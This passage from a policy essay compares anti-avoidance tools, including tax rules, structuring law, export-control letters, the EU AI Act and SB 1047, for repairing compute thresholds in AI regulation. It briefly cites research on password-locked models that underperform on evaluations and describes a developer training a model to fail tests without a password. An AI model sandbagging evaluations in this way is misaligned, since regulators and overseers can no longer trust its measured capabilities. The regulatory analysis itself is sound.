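HMRC must first ask an advisory panel for an opinion, which the courts have to take into account. The panel published its first opinion in August 2017, four years after the rule took effect. It found that taxpayers' arrangements to reward key employees with gold bullion were "abnormal and contrived" (Goodall, 2017, *Tax panel's opinion reinforces anti-avoidance regime*). Tax Adviser's *A review of cases that have gone to the GAAR panel* (2022) found that at least 80 percent of the 19 published opinions it reviewed concerned contrived employment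 schemes.

These opinions can't show how many schemes the rule deterred, and similar schemes keep reaching the panel. Ross Martin's *GAAR opinion IHT planning using an employee trust* describes opinions from 2020 and February 2025 on people who reduced their estates for inheritance tax by giving company shares to an employee trust. The panel rejected another such scheme in HMRC's *GAAR Advisory Panel opinion of 30 January 2026*. Some of the later cases may involve arrangements that predate the earlier opinions, so the repetition doesn't prove that the rule has failed.

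Tax Research UK's *The new General Anti-Abuse Rule panel is all from the tax profession* (2013) predicted that HMRC would be too afraid of an adverse opinion from the panel to use the rule much. Such fear could explain the rule's slow start, but so could the time it takes to investigate a tax return.

The penalty matters as much as the test. Suppose a scheme costs £100,000 in fees and would save £1 million in tax. If a taxpayer who loses only has to pay the tax, the scheme is worthwhile on average unless the chance of losing exceeds 90 percent. In 2016 Parliament added a penalty of 60 percent of the tax advantage, which lowers the break-even point to about 56 percent.

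In 2010 the US Congress wrote a similar judge-made rule, the economic-substance doctrine, into the tax code. Where the doctrine is relevant, a transaction must meaningfully change the taxpayer's economic position, apart from federal income tax effects, and must also have a substantial non-tax purpose. The penalty for failing the test is 20 percent of the unpaid tax, or 40 percent if the taxpayer didn't disclose the transaction, and good faith is no defence. Congress left the courts to decide when the doctrine is relevant.

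Neither rule applies to chips, but applying them to the A800 hypothetically shows how they differ. The chip would probably pass the American test, since it was a real product that Nvidia sold at a profit. The British test would be harder to pass, because the A800's effects did not fit the policy behind BIS's limits. Nvidia would still have a good defence, since an informed person could reasonably believe that a published limit leaves makers free to design below it.

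Rules of this kind address redesign but do almost nothing about drift, because desktop computers that become faster than an old limit aren't part of a contrived arrangement. The rules also require someone to prove a purpose. BIS's condition that a chip must already have sold in the United States avoids the need for that proof.

### Splitting one large amount into small ones

American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000. A customer with $45,000 could avoid a report by making five deposits of $9,000, so regulators required banks to add up all the cash deposits they know one person has made on the same day. This rule requires no proof of motive, but the customer can still use several banks or spread the deposits over a week. So in 1986 Congress made structuring, or splitting up transactions to avoid a report, a crime.

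Waldemar Ratzlaf owed a Reno casino $160,000 in blackjack losses and arrived with $100,000 in cash. The casino told him it would have to report a cash payment of more than $10,000, then lent him a limousine and an employee to take him round the local banks. He bought cashier's cheques for less than $10,000 each to avoid a report, a practice known as structuring. In *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994), the Supreme Court reversed his conviction by 5 votes to 4. The statute punished only "willful" violations, and prosecutors had not proved that Ratzlaf knew structuring was illegal. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg wrote for the majority that structuring isn't always sinister, since someone might, for example, make small deposits for fear that a bank's report would attract burglars.

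Congress removed the wilfulness requirement later that year. Prosecutors now have to prove that a person knew about the reports and split the money to avoid one, but not that he knew doing so was a crime. The change made convictions easier and exposed people whose money was legal. In 2017 the Treasury's inspector general for tax administration found that most structuring seizures in its sample involved lawfully earned money. Two years later, Congress restricted the tax authority's seizures to money that came from a crime or that the owner had split up to hide one.

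BIS's rule on "linked data centers" works like the banks' daily total, since it adds up computing regardless of motive. A ban on structuring would be more useful where two companies divide the training of a model, and one uses 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP while the other uses 2 × 10²⁴. If they divided the work to stay below 10²⁵, a regulator could add the amounts together. The ban would not affect a small firm that independently fine-tunes a large open model. But the regulator would need contracts or messages to prove that the companies had planned the division, and companies that understood the rule would avoid putting such a plan in writing.

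### Catch-alls and private letters

Since the early 1990s, American exporters have needed a licence even for unlisted goods if they know that the buyer will use them for nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or for missiles. Knowledge includes awareness that such use is highly probable, so an exporter can't ignore warning signs. This kind of end-use control can correct misfit, redesign and drift because it doesn't depend on the item's properties. But buyers lie about what they will do with the goods, and the control works better for a specialised pump than for an AI chip, which almost any buyer can plausibly want for civilian purposes. A catch-all based on similarity, like the drug analogue law, avoids the question of use but leads to disputes over what counts as similar.

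BIS can remove doubt about what an exporter knew by sending an "is informed" letter, which tells a company that it needs a licence for a particular item, buyer or destination. The main point in favour of these letters is speed. BIS wrote to Nvidia about its fastest chips in August 2022, about six weeks before it published the first AI chip rule, and later used another letter to restrict the H20.

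BIS can withdraw a letter as easily as it can send one. In May 2025 it told the leading suppliers of chip-design software, including Synopsys and Cadence, that they needed licences to sell to China, then lifted the requirement in early July as part of a trade agreement. Even if BIS was right about the risk in May, the risk can hardly have disappeared in about five weeks. Because BIS does not have to give public reasons for these controls, they are convenient to use in negotiations.

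### Designation and rebuttal

As a catch-all, the AI Act lets the Commission designate a model below 10²⁵ FLOP as having systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. Annex XIII lists seven criteria for this decision, including the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, test results and the number of users. The Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the EU market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. A provider with new reasons can ask the Commission to reconsider a designation after six months.

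Designation could cover a powerful distilled model that took only 10²⁴ FLOP to train. It can therefore correct any of the three kinds of gap, but only one model at a time, and only after somebody notices the model. The Commission's enforcement powers date from August 2026, so there is little experience to judge designation by.

Article 52 corrects in the opposite direction by letting a provider argue that a model above the threshold should not be in the category it defines. Together, the two powers make the number a starting point for an inquiry. Lawmakers can also set a lower number than they otherwise could, because providers of harmless models can contest the classification. BIS used the same approach when it presumed that most advanced foundry-made chips were controlled until someone showed otherwise.

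The cost of rebutting a presumption falls on the company that wants to escape it. A large company can pay for tests and lawyers, but a start-up may find it cheaper to accept the duties or keep its model off the market. A presumption also depends on how officials judge the rebuttals. If they accept nearly every one, the lower threshold achieves little.

### Changing the property that triggers the rule

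The other approach is to replace the proxy. In May 2024 the California Senate passed a version of SB 1047 that covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and any model that could reasonably be expected to perform as well as a 2024 model trained with that much computing. The second criterion was meant to keep the definition current as training became more efficient, according to *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*.

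After objections that the bill would stifle innovation, legislators dropped the alternative test and required covered models to have cost more than $100 million as well. Changing "or" to "and" meant that the second condition guarded against covering too many models instead of too few.

A capability test deals with drift better than any fixed compute threshold because it measures something much closer to the harm. However, a developer can't test a model before training it, so the test can't govern how the model is trained. Developers can also cheat. Yew and colleagues expect some to engage in "benchmark shopping", choosing tests on which their models look weak. They also cite research in which GPT-4 and Claude were fine-tuned so that a password in the prompt controlled how well the models scored. They compare this to Volkswagen's "defeat devices", which reduced a car's emissions only during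 tests.

A third option is to define the threshold relative to the largest training run so far. Kumar and Manning suggest that a regulator could update such a threshold every three months. If it covered every new model within a factor of ten of the largest, their median forecast is 14 to 16 models a year from 2025 to 2028, with 90 percent intervals that together run from 6 to 35. Within a factor of about three, the median is 6 to 8 a year. They forecast a median of 48 models crossing the fixed EU threshold in 2028 alone.

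A steady number of models is convenient for a regulator with a fixed staff, but it is a poor measure of danger. Epoch estimates that training Grok-3 took 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so a threshold at a tenth of that would be 4.6 × 10²⁵. A new model trained with as much compute as Llama 3.1, 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, would be exempt because another company had trained a larger model, even though that would not change the new model's abilities. Kumar and Manning acknowledge that the choice of threshold depends on whether risk comes from the absolute amount of training or from being near the frontier. Developers would also need to know the size of their rivals' largest runs, which many companies keep secret.

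A law could instead apply to whatever regulators don't yet understand. *Legal Considerations* gives the example of the US Toxic Substances Control Act, which restricts any "new" chemical, meaning one not on a list the Environmental Protection Agency maintains. Unlike under a typical drug schedule, a redesigned molecule is controlled because it isn't on the list. A similar AI law would stop covering models as officials became familiar with their abilities. This would address redesign and drift well, but someone would have to decide when a model is different enough to count as new, and a familiar model can still be dangerous.

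### Regulating the company

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes applying the law to large developers instead of particular models. Its sample text covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion in the previous calendar year on developing broadly capable AI, or who plans to spend that much in the current one.

One argument for regulating companies rather than models concerns AI systems that do AI research. Suppose a covered model discovers a more efficient design, and its developer uses the design to train a new model with less compute than the threshold. It is unclear whether the new model should be covered because of its origin, or whether a third model designed with its help should be covered too. If the law covers the company, nobody has to answer these questions. The company's spending also includes the failed runs and synthetic data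 that cause many problems when regulators count FLOP.

Ball and Ramakrishnan add that some risks don't belong to any one model, such as an employee who sabotages a company's safety systems. They compare AI developers to banks, which American law often regulates by size because a bank's products can become risky overnight if its internal processes fail. They also expect the group of leading companies to change more slowly than the models do, so the threshold would need revising less often.

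A company could divide its research among affiliates that each spend less than $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that banking and labour law already have tests for treating companies under common control as one, and that the split would be obvious in an industry with so few leading firms.

The more serious objection is that company size is also a proxy. Bommasani and colleagues warn that general measures such as the number of employees would miss small developers of influential models, such as DeepSeek, and catch huge firms in other industries that are only trying out AI. A threshold for AI research spending would largely avoid catching those huge firms, because a supermarket chain's other spending doesn't count, but it would still miss small developers. If a training run at the EU threshold costs $14 million in computing, a company could pay for 70 of them in a year and stay below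 $1 billion, leaving aside salaries and other research.

Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that their approach may be inadequate if dangerous abilities spread to models well behind the frontier, and that they have no very good answer for that case. Company-based rules therefore work best against leading developers redesigning individual models, and worst against drift that makes powerful models cheap. A law can combine the approaches, for example by imposing duties on the whole company once it has trained a single model above 10²⁶ FLOP.

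### Changing the number

Lawmakers can also let an agency revise the threshold. The speed of revision has varied enormously.

| Threshold | Set | Next change | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIS limits on DRAM | December 2024 | January 2025 | About six weeks |
| US limit for tier 3 computers | October 2000 | January 2001 | About three months |
| BIS limits on AI chips | October 2022 | October 2023 | 12 months |
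| EU threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP | December 2023 (agreed) | Under review in 2026 | More than two years |
| MTOPS as the measure of computer speed | In use by 1993 | Replaced in 2006 | More than 12 years |
| $10,000 limit for US cash reports | Early 1970s | None for 50 years | More than 50 years |

In the two computer entries, officials raised the limit repeatedly but took far longer to replace the measure, because a new number fits into the existing rule while a new measure requires everybody to learn new accounting. Even a number may go unchanged if nobody has to review it, as happened with the cash limit. Inflation kept lowering its real value, so banks had to report ever more ordinary transactions.

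An American agency usually has to publish a proposal, invite comments, respond to them and then wait at least 30 days before the final rule takes effect. *Legal Considerations* puts the time from proposal to final rule at several months to several years, and White House review of important rules typically adds several months. BIS is quicker partly because Congress has exempted export controls from most of these steps. In the EU, Parliament and the member states have three months to object to a delegated act and can extend this by three more.

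Congress could let other agencies issue a rule first and take comments afterwards, as *The role of compute thresholds* suggests. It could also set review dates. In a survey for the Administrative Conference of the United States, every agency reported that periodic reviews had led to substantive improvements at least some of the time. Agencies were also more likely to carry out reviews when they had a fixed interval, such as every three years. The evidence is modest because the agencies were judging their own work, but setting a review date adds little burden.

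The wording of the delegation matters more now that *Loper Bright* has ended *Chevron* deference. In 2010 the Department of Energy decided that "small electric motors" included those of up to 3 horsepower. Manufacturers argued that motors of 1 to 3 horsepower were too powerful to be small. A court found the statute ambiguous and deferred to the department, but today it would have to choose the better reading itself. *Legal Considerations* recommends that Congress expressly authorise an agency to define and update the term. A narrow authorisation can correct drift but not misfit, because an agency that may change only the amount of training compute might not be able to consider anything else. SB 1047, for example, would have let a state agency revise its FLOP thresholds but not its $100 million requirement.

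### Less certainty, more discretion

In Kaplow's terms, most of these methods turn part of a rule into a standard, because officials decide some of the law's content after people have acted. A company can no longer be sure whether its product is covered by checking it against the definition. Determined avoiders may accept the risk and raise their prices to cover it, while a cautious firm may withdraw a harmless product. Advance rulings reduce this uncertainty, as ATF's classification of new firearms does, but HMRC offers no formal clearance under the anti-abuse rule. Delegated updating creates the least uncertainty of these methods, since companies can rely on the current number until it changes.

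Discretion also attracts lobbying. The officials who decide whether a chip or model is dangerous need technical advice, and many of the people who can give it work for the companies concerned. Lawfare, a legal publication, discusses a proposal for an industry self-regulatory organisation whose rules would bind all frontier AI developers. Companies could appeal to a supervising agency and then to a federal court. Critics worry that the industry would capture the organisation or that its rules would be stifling. Tax Research UK raised a similar concern about the anti-abuse panel. Companies can lobby over a fixed number too, but mainly while lawmakers are choosing it, whereas a designation power gives them a reason to lobby over every decision.

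### Repairing a weak definition

Suppose a law covers any general-purpose model that its developer trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Its purpose is to let an agency examine models that could help people carry out cyberattacks. A developer distils a model from a larger one, using 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the law's count. The new model solves 76 percent of the agency's hacking tasks, while the weakest model above the threshold solves 70 percent. The new model falls just below the threshold, so the law doesn't cover it, even though it is at least as dangerous as some models the law covers.

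The drafters first add a rebuttable presumption that a model is covered if it took more than 10²⁴ FLOP to train and solves at least 70 percent of the tasks. A developer can rebut this by showing, for example, that its model can't combine the separate steps into a working attack. The drafters also let the agency designate any other model, provided that it publishes its reasons and the duties begin 60 days later, so that nobody is punished for releasing a model before the agency has designated it.

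The distilled model is now covered. Its developer could weaken the model until it solves fewer than 70 percent of the tasks, which would remove some of the danger. The developer could also train the model to fail unless the user enters a password, although the agency can make that harder by running the tests itself with unpublished tasks.

The developer could instead distil the model again, using only 9 × 10²³ FLOP. If the smaller model solves 50 percent of the tasks, the law has achieved much of its purpose. If it still solves 72 percent, the presumption does not cover it and the agency has to designate it. If the computing needed for a given ability falls to a third each year, developers would be able to reach 72 percent with that much computing in about two years, even without trying to avoid the law, so the drafters should also set a review date.

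The revised definition also imposes costs on developers of harmless models. Suppose 40 other models a year take between 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ FLOP to train, and 12 of them solve at least 70 percent of the tasks. Nine of the 12 are harmless, but each one's developer must spend €50,000 and three months on a rebuttal to show it. The original definition would have avoided these rebuttals but missed the other three models and the distilled one. The rebuttals cost €450,000 in total, or €112,500 for each of the four models the agency can now examine. That is cheap if one of the four could help someone shut down a hospital's computers, but expensive if the agency's tasks measure little more than skill at puzzles.
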